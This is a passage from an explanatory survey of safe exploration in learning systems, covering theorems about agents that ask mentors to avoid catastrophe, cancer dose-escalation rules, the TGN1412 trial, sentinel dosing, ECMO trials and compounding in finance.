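- A list of safe states and actions is not enough, because the same action can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one.
- It is not enough that a way back certainly exists. If the learner can't tell which of two paths leads home, it may take the wrong one.
- An average of the possible models can be misleading. Suppose a door is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. The average model has a door that opens on half of all attempts, so a learner planning with it would expect to get through eventually.

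Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It first finds the best policy for returning, with a penalty for moves whose outcome is uncertain, and then looks for the most informative exploration policy that keeps the estimated chance of return above $\delta$.

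They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, and it could measure the height of nearby ground before driving there. Caution helped it learn, because an unrestricted explorer soon got stuck in a crater and discovered little after that. The cautious rover gained more than twice as much information about the terrain with $\delta = 0.98$, and about eleven times as much with $\delta = 0.70$.

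The rule excludes good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A clinic that followed it strictly could not perform an operation that permanently cures a patient, because the patient could not return to the earlier condition. The rule also allows severe harm from which the patient later recovers. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore requires both a way back and a separate safety limit, and concludes from its Mars simulations that neither requirement is enough alone.

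The rover also needs advance information about the ground. A learner facing an unlabelled button that might be a trap has nothing to measure from a distance, and with a high $\delta$ it never presses the button.

### Chances of avoiding catastrophe

When a learner can't inspect a danger on its own, it may be able to ask someone who understands the danger. Plaut and colleagues model this in their 2025 paper on avoiding catastrophe. In each round $t$, the learner sees an input $x_t$, such as a patient's test results. It then either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do.

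The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, assuming that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

which is its chance of getting through all $T$ rounds without a catastrophe. If the chance is 0.999 for each of 1,000 patients, the average payoff looks excellent, but the product is only about 0.37.

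Regret here is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's product. A regret of 0.01 means that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 99% of the mentor's. Ordinary regret bounds only require the average regret per round to tend to zero as $T$ grows, but here the total must tend to zero. This is possible because the designer chooses the agent's settings for a particular $T$ and makes them stricter from the start for longer runs.

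The agent never observes the payoffs. After a risky choice that happened to end well, it sees only that no catastrophe occurred. It therefore learns entirely from the mentor's answers, and it needs some way to apply an answer about one case to another. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that what is safe in one case is probably safe in a similar one. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, the assumption is that for any two inputs

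$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

So if the agent uses the mentor's answer for $x'$ in case $x$, it loses at most $L$ times the distance between the two cases. In the paper's example, if a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, a similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe to ignore. If $L$ were 0.1 per millimetre, relying on the earlier answer would add at most 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe. The constant $L$ plays much the same role as in SafeOpt, except that this agent doesn't need to be given its value.

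### Why occasional questions are not enough

Local generalization and a mentor who would never cause a catastrophe are not enough to keep an agent safe. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of questions the agent asks the mentor grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then in the worst case the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe tends to 1.

The proof uses a problem with two actions and inputs drawn uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1, a range it divides into $f$ equal sections. In each section, a separate coin flip can decide which action is perfectly safe. The other action is safe at the edges but gets riskier towards the middle, where its payoff falls to $1 - L/(2f)$. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. Because the coin flips are separate, a learner cannot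 use an answer about one section to infer which action is safe in another.

Using more sections makes it harder for the agent to ask about all of them but makes each mistake less dangerous. The proof balances these effects by using about $\sqrt{QT}$ sections for an agent that asks $Q$ questions in $T$ rounds.

Suppose $L = 1$ and the agent asks 10,000 questions in a million rounds. There are then 100,000 sections. Even if the agent never asks about the same section twice, it has no information about 90% of them. It can only guess in those sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake has an average chance of one in 400,000 of causing a catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 32%. With a million questions in a billion rounds, that chance falls to about 2%.

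### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

The construction needs a mentor whose behaviour becomes more complicated as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues' positive result therefore limits this complexity by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, the rules "give drug A if the reading is above some threshold, otherwise drug B" have a VC dimension of 1. With two patients, no such rule gives drug A to the one with the lower reading and drug B to the other.

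This version of the result also assumes that inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. A second version drops that assumption but requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter limit.

For two possible actions, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. It gives every candidate policy a weight and picks one at random according to the weights. This is a standard online learning method called Hedge.
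2. In a fixed fraction of rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
3. In every round, it looks for a similar recorded case in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If there is none within a set distance, it asks the mentor and records the case.
4. If it hasn't asked, it takes the action that its chosen policy recommends.

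Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds. When the agent makes a mistake, the mentor has chosen the same action in a nearby case, so the added risk is at most $L$ times the allowed distance.

This example uses a million rounds, a single input between 0 and 1, and $L = 1$, and ignores constants and logarithms. The allowed distance is then 0.0001. The agent asks 100,000 questions at random, in 10% of rounds, and about 10,000 more on unfamiliar inputs. It makes about 100 mistakes, each with an added risk of at most 0.0001, so its total regret is about 0.01. Including the logarithm from the bound would raise this to about 0.14.

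In general, with one-dimensional inputs, the number of questions grows as $T^{5/6}$ and regret shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Over a billion rounds, the agent would ask a question in about 3% of rounds, and its regret would be about 0.001.

The same bounds apply to the sum of the payoffs, which may suit a clinic better because a clinic keeps operating after a death. With the sum, a regret of 0.01 means that the learner causes 0.01 more catastrophes in expectation than the mentor would over the million patients.

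The results get much worse as the number of input features grows. The table again covers a million rounds and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Input features | Questions | Regret | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, relative to the mentor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 5 | 530,000 | 0.29 | 75% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 60% |

With ten features, regret would take $10^{42}$ rounds to fall to 0.01. Computing time is another obstacle, because the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a list that approximates the whole class. In the one-feature example, the list has at most 410,000 policies under the proof's bound if the VC dimension is 1, and at most about $10^{28}$ if it is 5.

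### Earning reward as well

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still accomplish very little. The 2025 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions, without resets and while asking only occasional questions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) proved that it can.

One way to evaluate an agent that has a mentor is to compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting point. If only the agent falls into a trap, that mistake counts against it for the rest of the run.

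An algorithm that avoids catastrophe well enough also earns high reward without any changes. The agent never observes the payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the catastrophe guarantee holds for every permitted set of payoffs at once. We can therefore define catastrophe, even after the run, as entering any group of states, and the agent can be only slightly more likely than the mentor to have entered it. This means the agent and the mentor visit similar states about equally often and earn similar rewards. If the catastrophe regret is at most $R$, the lost reward is at most $(T+1)R$. The proof assumes that local generalization also holds for the effects of actions. If the agent uses the mentor's answer from a similar state, the probabilities of the next states must be close to those under the mentor's choice for the current state.

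Plaut and colleagues use different settings in this paper, which lead to fewer questions and a higher risk. With one-dimensional states and a million rounds, the agent asks about 32,000 questions, has a catastrophe regret of about 0.03 and loses about 32,000 points of reward out of a possible million. With ten dimensions, the bound on lost reward is about 530,000 points. They acknowledge that their bounds are only slightly better than the trivial ones when there are many dimensions.

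The agent also gives up the chance to discover a policy better than the mentor's, because it learns only what the mentor would do and ignores the rewards. If the mentor always gives the clinic's standard treatment, the agent will learn to give it too and will never find the treatment that works for 70% of patients.

### Pessimism about things that have never happened

A Bayesian agent can use its own observations as well as the mentor's advice. It starts with a prior, a probability for each possible model of the world, and updates these probabilities as it learns. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent of this kind that plans for the worst case.

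At each step, the agent collects its most probable world models until their total probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among those models. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, it randomly draws a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value in that world exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

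Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while its chance of asking for help tends to zero. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that a program can recognise within set limits on computing time and memory. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it, rather than the mentor, is at most

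$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true model. The constant $c_E$ is the prior probability of a "doomsday" version of that model, divided by $w(\mu)$. The doomsday version matches reality until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever.

The true model and the doomsday version make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no amount of data from before then can make the doomsday version less likely relative to the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always includes the doomsday version in its worst-case calculation, so any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. This reverses the argument that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything, which relied on an imagined world that becomes perfect after one more attempt.

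The theorem can require extreme pessimism. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 0.001 and its doomsday version is a tenth as likely. With $\beta = 0.95$, the bound is 500, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A bound of 1% would require a $\beta$ of 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action for a while at the start, so that the true model becomes more probable. If its probability rose to one half, a $\beta$ of 0.9995 would be enough for the 1% bound.

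*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number (not the constant in local generalization). An agent used to high rewards has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. With $L = 999$, this happens if the agent sees at least a 0.2% chance of receiving the minimum reward from then on, even if it otherwise expects the maximum.

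The agent also lets a mentor take over at random times, and does so less often as it learns. Its regret against its best mentor grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, whereas Cohen and Hutter could not say how quickly their agent would catch up. But with a discount factor of 0.99, under the theorem's schedule, a mentor is still in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and about a quarter of the time after a billion.

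The value of $L$ needed to guarantee that the agent is never the first to cause an event doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. The upper bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety rises in proportion to $L$, so protection against complicated events can require much more of the mentors' time.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent treats good and bad novelty alike. It could avoid an unprecedented cure as strictly as an unprecedented disaster, unless a mentor produces the cure first.

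### Learning which actions an advisor considers safe

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows how a learner can do much better than its advisor while avoiding traps. The advisor must be "sane", meaning it never enters a trap and in every state has at least some minimum probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about both the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals it picks one at random, favoring those it currently believes are more likely, and plans the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the learner takes the action, which is safe because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If not, it lets the advisor act and updates its beliefs from the result.

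Suppose one of two buttons is a trap, and the learner doesn't know which. It delegates the choice to an advisor once and sees which button the advisor presses. A sane advisor would never press the trap, so the learner can conclude that the trap is the button the advisor didn't press, and carry on alone.

An advisor who makes the best choice only 10% of the time is good enough, because the learner can work out for itself which of the safe actions is best. The learner also needs little help, since making its planning horizon 10,000 times longer raises the bound on how often it delegates to the advisor only about tenfold.

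However, the regret bound depends heavily on the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who makes the best choice at least 10% of the time, it is no better than the trivial bound until the horizon exceeds about 32 million steps, even ignoring constants.

### How good does the mentor have to be?

Most of these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. If a doctor makes a fatal error with one patient in 10,000, a clinic that treats a million patients can expect 100 deaths, and an agent that performs just as well would also cause 100. For a 99% chance of no fatal errors among those million patients, the doctor's error rate would have to be about one in 100 million. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no mentor is almost always safe at a task, perhaps nobody should use AI for it.

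An unsafe advisor is an even bigger problem for Kosoy's method. The learner treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it, so an advisor who occasionally enters a trap can lead the learner to enter it repeatedly.

Cohen and Hutter point out that their agent's mentor only has to know something safe to do, whereas in some other systems a supervisor has to recognise and block dangerous plans, which can be very hard if the danger is complicated. Knowing something safe to do can still be difficult if the mentor takes over in a situation it would never have got into itself. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study how well mentors can stay safe when they have to deal with the results of another policy's actions.

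These theorems also assume that the mentor answers immediately, before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues have in mind a doctor overseeing an AI surgeon, or a backup driver in an autonomous car. If each answer took one minute, 100,000 questions would take about 1,670 hours. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might take to respond, so the agent would need a safe way to wait.

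### Does the agent know when to ask?

Plaut and colleagues' agent needs to measure accurately how similar a new case is to its earlier ones, though it doesn't need a full description of what makes cases similar. Their X-ray example shows why this is difficult. If spots become dangerous just above 3 mm, a 3.1 mm spot differs from a 3 mm spot in the way that matters, although the two look almost identical. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

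Even a small error rate in detecting unfamiliar inputs matters. In the one-feature example, the agent asks the mentor about roughly 10,000 unfamiliar inputs. If the detector missed one in 1,000 of them, the agent would act without asking on about ten. Its actions in those cases might not resemble anything the mentor had approved, so the theorem would no longer limit the added risk to 0.0001 each. A single fatal choice among them would add far more regret than the 0.01 expected for the whole run.

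The Bayesian agents don't need a measure of distance, but their guarantees assume that the true model of the world is among those they consider. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption almost harmless by including every model a computer could simulate, but the resulting agent is not computable, and neither is Ebtekar and Cohen's. Kosoy's finite list of models is more manageable, but somebody has to make sure it includes the true model.

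A bad prior can be dangerous even if the true model is on the list. Aryal, Azam and colleagues tested this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), using a bandit problem with two arms. One arm paid 1 on 30% of tries and the other paid 1 on 70%. In "risky" worlds, the better-looking arm could also lose 1,000. Their regret figures imply that this loss happened on about 1% of tries, in runs of about 100 rounds.

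When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian learner whose prior probability of a risky world was only 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for a Bayesian learner with the correct prior. Under the wrong prior, the better-looking arm had an expected payoff of about 0.6 and the other arm 0.3, so the learner kept playing the better-looking one.

Aryal and colleagues' own learner also had a rate of 4%, without needing information about how common risky worlds were. It assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives a reward more often, but none to whether the world is safe or risky. Instead, it scores each arm by the worse of those two possibilities. The designer still had to include the risky worlds among the learner's hypotheses.

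This protection led to much higher regret when the danger was rare. When 1% of worlds were risky, the cautious learner's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian learner with the correct prior. In a safe world, a learner would reach a regret of 39.6 by playing the worse arm 99 times.

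## How is exploration kept safe in medicine?

Drug developers faced the problem of safe exploration before machine learning researchers did. When people first take a new drug, nobody knows what dose they can tolerate, and doctors may not be able to undo the harm from too high a dose. Researchers therefore start with a dose they expect to be safe and raise it in steps, using the results so far to decide whether to go higher. SafeOpt expands its safe set in much the same way.

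In cancer trials, the goal is usually to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* defines this as the dose at which a chosen share of patients is expected to have a side effect serious enough to limit the dose, called a dose-limiting toxicity. That share is often around 30%. Cancer patients may accept this risk because their disease is deadly and stronger doses may work better.

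### Three rules for raising a dose

The oldest of the common rules is called 3+3:

1. Treat three patients at the current dose.
2. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, move up to the next dose. If two or three do, stop. If exactly one does, treat three more patients at the same dose.
3. If none of the three extra patients has a toxicity, move up. Otherwise stop.

When the trial stops, the researchers usually take the next lower dose as the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). The rule needs no statistics, and *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) calls it by far the most used design in dose-finding cancer trials. But it is imprecise. If a dose causes toxicity in 10% of patients, the rule moves past it 91% of the time. That falls to 49% for a dose that causes toxicity in 30% of patients, and to 17% for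 one that does so in 50%.

The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in 1990, starts with an assumed curve relating dose to toxicity and updates it as results come in from every dose. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target. The method treats a dose that is slightly too high as no worse than one that is slightly too low.

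Escalation with overdose control (EWOC), which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced in 1998, is more cautious about overdoses. The designer sets a cap $\alpha$, often 25%, and the next patient gets the highest dose $x$ for which

$$\Pr(x > \text{MTD} \mid \text{data so far}) \le \alpha.$$

According to *GUIP1*, which describes software for such trials, this keeps the expected share of patients who receive an overdose at or below $\alpha$. The calculation depends on the designer's model of how toxicity rises with dose.

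### One decision, worked through

Suppose a trial's target toxicity rate is 30%. None of three patients had a dose-limiting toxicity at 10 mg, and one of six did at 20 mg. The investigators must now decide whether to give the next patient 30 mg. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume only three dose–toxicity curves are possible.

| If patients are | Toxicity at 10 mg | At 20 mg | At 30 mg | MTD | Probability before the trial | Probability now |
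|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 15% | 30% | 50% | 20 mg | 40% | 29% |
| Average | 5% | 15% | 30% | 30 mg | 40% | 54% |
| Tolerant | 2% | 5% | 15% | 40 mg | 20% | 17% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For example, if patients are sensitive, the chance of these results is proportional to $0.85^3 \times 0.30 \times 0.70^5$, or about 0.031. If they are average, the figure is 0.057.

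The 3+3 rule moves up to 30 mg because only one of six patients had a toxicity. The continual reassessment method also chooses 30 mg, because the estimated toxicity rate there, averaged over the three curves, is 33%, which is closer to the target than the 18% at 20 mg. EWOC stays at 20 mg because the chance that 30 mg is an overdose is 29%, above the 25% cap.

If the next patient takes 20 mg without a toxicity, the chance that 30 mg is an overdose drops to 24.8%, and EWOC allows that dose. If that patient has a toxicity, the chance rises to 49.5%. Some designers raise the cap as a trial goes on. Wheeler (2016) warns in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials* that the rule can then recommend a higher dose straight after a toxicity. Here, that would happen if the cap had reached 50%.

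The prior probabilities matter too. If the designer had initially considered the three curves equally likely, the chance of an overdose at 30 mg would have been 24.9%, and EWOC would have allowed that dose one patient earlier.

Doctors have used EWOC with real patients. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes a trial of ceritinib, a lung cancer drug, that used a 25% cap. But in June 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration rejected a proposal to use EWOC and required a variant of 3+3 called accelerated titration. Rogatko and colleagues then compared the two in simulations and found that accelerated titration performed poorly against three versions of EWOC. One of the researchers had helped invent EWOC, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

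### When the first dose is the dangerous one

All three rules assume that the starting dose is reasonably safe. In London on 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells, and two received a placebo. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first infusion was at 08:00 and the sixth at 09:00. Symptoms began one to two hours after the drug was given, too late for one volunteer's reaction to protect the others.

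By midnight all six volunteers who had received the drug needed intensive care. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) reports that all six had multiorgan failure. They survived, but *Sentinel Dosing* (Bonate, Rogge and colleagues, 2025) reports that all still had memory difficulties two years later and that one had needed finger amputations.

The researchers based the starting dose on a level that seemed harmless in animals. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, suggests that the drug may have been so much more potent in people because its target differs subtly between humans and other primates. According to Bonate and colleagues, the dose nearly saturated that target in the volunteers.

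The Royal Statistical Society describes a letter, on the drug company's notepaper, in which an immunologist had rated the risk of a severe immune reaction as low but said it could not be ruled out. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the plan to treat the volunteers so soon after one another.

The British government appointed an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff to investigate. Its final report, published in December 2006, made 22 recommendations. Bonate and colleagues say that these included leaving an appropriate interval between dosing one volunteer and the next, and starting at the lowest dose likely to have a measurable effect in humans instead of relying on the highest dose that seems harmless in animals.

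The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) recommends giving the drug to one participant before the rest of the group, a practice called sentinel dosing. If the trial uses a placebo, a second participant can receive it at the same time. The researchers then wait and review the results before treating the others. Sponsors can skip sentinel dosing if they give a clear scientific reason based on the level of risk. The guideline also recommends that healthy volunteers normally start below the dose expected to have a pharmacological effect. The agency still listed this version as current in August 2026.

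US guidance is less specific about timing. Bonate and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that the FDA had issued no guidance on sentinel dosing, although the agency apparently asks for it in many trials. FDA slides list staggered dosing as an option for sponsors. For the starting dose, the FDA's non-binding June draft, *Quantitative Systems Pharmacology (QSP)-Based Dose Selection* (2026), covers using computer models of the body to estimate the lowest dose likely to have an effect. AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026) reports that the FDA considers this approach especially useful for drugs that can activate T cells or trigger cytokine release, as TGN1412 did.

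### What one participant can reveal

Sentinel dosing would have spared five of the six volunteers, because TGN1412 harmed everyone who received it. Sentinel dosing gives much less protection against a danger that affects only some people. If a drug seriously harms 10% of those who take it, the sentinel has a 90% chance of being fine. Even if six participants are unharmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level.

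Harm can also take days to appear. Bonate and colleagues describe a trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug for nerve pain, in which participants took repeated doses and the severe reactions, one of them fatal, appeared on the fifth and sixth days. It is unclear whether giving the drug to a sentinel, a participant dosed before the others, would have helped.

Bonate and colleagues argue that regulators and ethics committees should require sentinel dosing only when a drug's risks justify it, for example when the drug works in a new way or animal tests poorly predict its effects in people. They point out that in trials at one company's research unit, 34 of 11,028 healthy participants had serious adverse events, only 11 of them related to the study drug, and none of the 34 events was life-threatening. They worry that a sentinel who stays healthy may create a false sense of security and that a blanket requirement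 adds delay and cost. They overstate how inflexible the European guideline is, because it allows exceptions.

### Learning algorithms with simulated patients

Dose-escalation trials usually compare a few doses of one drug, but a doctor treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has to choose doses repeatedly as the patient's condition changes. In *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) designed an algorithm for such problems that limits how much each patient can lose to exploration.

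Their limit is stricter than the episode-wise constraints described earlier. For each action, the learner estimates how much worse the patient's expected outcome would be if it took that action and then followed a baseline policy, compared with following the baseline from the start of that step. For each patient, these losses must total no more than a budget $\eta$, and later improvements cannot offset them. The learner also updates the baseline after every patient, so once it has good evidence for a better treatment, it must judge new experiments against that treatment.

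Suppose survival scores 1, death scores 0, and the budget is 0.10. The learner follows an optimistic policy until its pessimistic estimate of the total loss exceeds half the budget, or 0.05, and then switches to the baseline. If the first experimental dose might lower the patient's chance of survival by 4 percentage points and the second by 2, the learner switches after the second. Xu and colleagues assume that no single action can add more than half the budget to the loss, so the last experiment can't take the total above 0.10. This assumption excludes any dose that might kill a patient who would otherwise probably survive.

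If the algorithm explored only until the budget ran out, it would leave the later stages of treatment unexplored. It therefore records the patient's condition when it stops experimenting. It treats the next patient with the baseline until that patient reaches the same condition, then resumes the optimistic policy. Parts of several patients' treatments together make up one complete experimental course.

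Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulations, not on real patients. The sepsis simulator, built from hospital records, had 750 patient conditions and 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Each learner started with 500 past courses of treatment and then treated 50,000 simulated patients for up to 20 steps each. The results were averages over at least four runs.

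In the sepsis test, the new algorithm kept to its limit "most of the time". Garcelon and colleagues' episodic algorithm and an unrestricted optimistic learner both broke the limit significantly more often. The new algorithm had higher regret than either, but the difference shrank as the budget grew.

Xu and colleagues say that each violation means a patient received a failed treatment or had an adverse outcome. But this limit, like the episode-wise constraints, applies only to expected outcomes. The simulator may also be wrong about the drugs' effects. If doctors gave higher doses to sicker patients, the records could make those doses look more dangerous than they are.

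The HIV simulation tracked six measurements of each patient's condition. Every five days for 1,000 days, the learner chose whether to give each of two types of drug, so it had four options each time. Each learner treated 1,000 simulated patients, and the results were averages over at least nine runs. The table shows each method's highest return, a score that combines treatment benefits and side effects.

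| Method | Highest return, in millions |
|---|---|
| New algorithm, budget 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| New algorithm, budget 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
| New algorithm, budget 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Learner that always follows the cautious baseline | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Epsilon-greedy learner | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

The new algorithm broke the limit much less often than ordinary learning. Xu and colleagues also say that the algorithm achieved higher returns than the cautious learner, but the differences are small, and it did slightly worse at a budget of 60.

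Their theorem doesn't cover either test. It doesn't apply to continuous measurements like those in the HIV simulation. It also assumes that every policy takes a patient from any condition to any other within half a course of treatment, on average. This is impossible with 750 conditions and 20 steps, because under any fixed policy, getting from some condition to some other takes at least 749 steps on average. The assumption also rules out death, since a patient who dies can't return to any other condition. Even if the theorem applied, one term in its regret bound for the sepsis test would exceed two quadrillion points, though a learner could lose at most one million.

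### Learning algorithms with real patients

Doctors have used safe learning algorithms to adjust spinal cord stimulation, in which electrodes stimulate nerves to help a paralysed patient move. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) tested StageOpt, a variant of SafeOpt, on one patient with paralysis in all four limbs. StageOpt first expands the set of settings it can certify as safe, then looks for the best one.

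Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the StageOpt algorithm searched for patterns of stimulation that improved the patient's grip. It chose patterns for a set of 32 electrodes, and the researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths separately. The algorithm tried no unsafe pattern. After about 400 trials, it was finding patterns that worked better than the physician's best choice.

If the trials were independent, finding no unsafe patterns in 564 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.5%. The study had only one patient and no comparison group, and Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the patient's condition doesn't improve over time. Some of the gain could therefore have come from ten weeks of practice.

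*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a second test on a real patient. The initial data came from 132 trials with standard settings. After that, the algorithm chose the settings in 441 of 504 trials and a therapist chose the rest. Therapists supervised every trial, and the algorithm could choose only electrode arrangements consistent with clinical experience.

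Spinal stimulation suits this kind of learning unusually well. In the second test, each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds and the researchers could measure the muscle response immediately. A bad setting can cause pain or slow rehabilitation, but doctors can switch it off. When an algorithm chooses sepsis drugs, it might take days to see whether the patient survives, and nobody can reverse a fatal dose.

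### Who should bear the cost of learning?

A cautious rule protects the patient being treated now, but it can keep a better treatment from later patients. The conflict was especially sharp in trials of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) for newborns with failing lungs. An ECMO machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it.

In 1985 Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a trial comparing ECMO with conventional treatment in infants, designed so that fewer of them would get the worse treatment. The trial assigned each infant's treatment as if by drawing a ball from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. A survival added a ball for the treatment the infant had received, and a death added a ball for the other treatment. The first infant received ECMO and survived, and the second received conventional treatment and died, which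 made the odds three to one in favour of ECMO for the third. All the later infants received ECMO and survived, so the trial ended with eleven survivors on ECMO and one death on conventional treatment.

Critics objected that one infant was far too small a comparison group. If the treatments were equally good and exactly one of the twelve infants was going to die, an ordinary random draw would put that infant in the conventional group one time in twelve. The infant who received conventional treatment might also have been sicker than the others. *Pediatric ECMO Research* notes that this trial and a later one with an adaptive design were both controversial for how they assigned treatments and obtained consent.

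The second trial took place in Boston. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports that 28 of 29 infants survived on ECMO, compared with 6 of 10 on conventional treatment. It also cites a review of four trials in newborns, in which 77% of infants survived with ECMO and 44% with conventional treatment.

These figures support both sides of the dispute. If they are the true survival rates, a trial that assigns 50 infants to each treatment would lead to about 16 deaths that ECMO could have prevented, and an adaptive design could avoid most of them. But if the adaptive trial's evidence is so weak that doctors give another 500 infants conventional treatment before they are convinced, ECMO could have prevented about 165 deaths among those infants. An algorithm that minimises regret creates the same difficulty, because it stops using a treatment that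 seems worse before there is much evidence about it.

A strict limit on each patient's risk could have prevented the discovery. Before anyone has tried ECMO on a newborn, the survival rate with it might be zero, so an infant who receives it could lose a 44% chance of survival. A learner that may lower each patient's chance of survival by at most 10 percentage points couldn't take that risk without evidence from elsewhere.

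The usual justification for assigning treatments at random is equipoise, meaning that doctors don't yet have enough evidence to know which treatment is better. *CESAR*, the plan for a later ECMO trial in adults, relied on this argument. Even a promising treatment needs testing: according to *Ethics in extracorporeal life support*, only one of four trials in adults with respiratory failure confirmed the advantage seen in newborns.

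The acceptable level of risk also depends on who takes part in the trial. Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from a first trial, and the EMA considers it inappropriate to look for their maximum tolerated dose. For seriously ill patients, the EMA warns in its guideline that a very low starting dose may be inappropriate because it may not help them.

Adults can agree to take a risk if researchers explain it to them, but newborns can't. After the TGN1412 trial, the Royal Statistical Society recommended that volunteers know every aspect of a trial's design except which treatment they will receive. It also called for public debate on how much risk healthy volunteers should be allowed to take and whether they should be paid more for greater risks.

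## How is exploration kept safe in finance?

An exploration budget suits finance better than medicine, because a bank can earn back money it loses on an experiment, as long as it has enough capital left to carry on. But investment returns compound, so expected payoff can be the wrong thing to maximise.

### When gains and losses compound

A bet that returns +60% or −50% with equal chance has a mean return of +5% a round. An investor who starts with 100 and stakes everything in each of two rounds ends up with 256, 80, 80 or 25, all equally likely. The average is 110.25, but three of the four results are losses. One win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so over a long run wealth is typically multiplied by about $\sqrt{0.8}$ ≈ 0.89 per round, a loss of about 11%.

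After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 13,150 and the median is about 0.0014. Only about 3% of investors end up with more than they started with, and a few investors with enormous gains account for the high mean.

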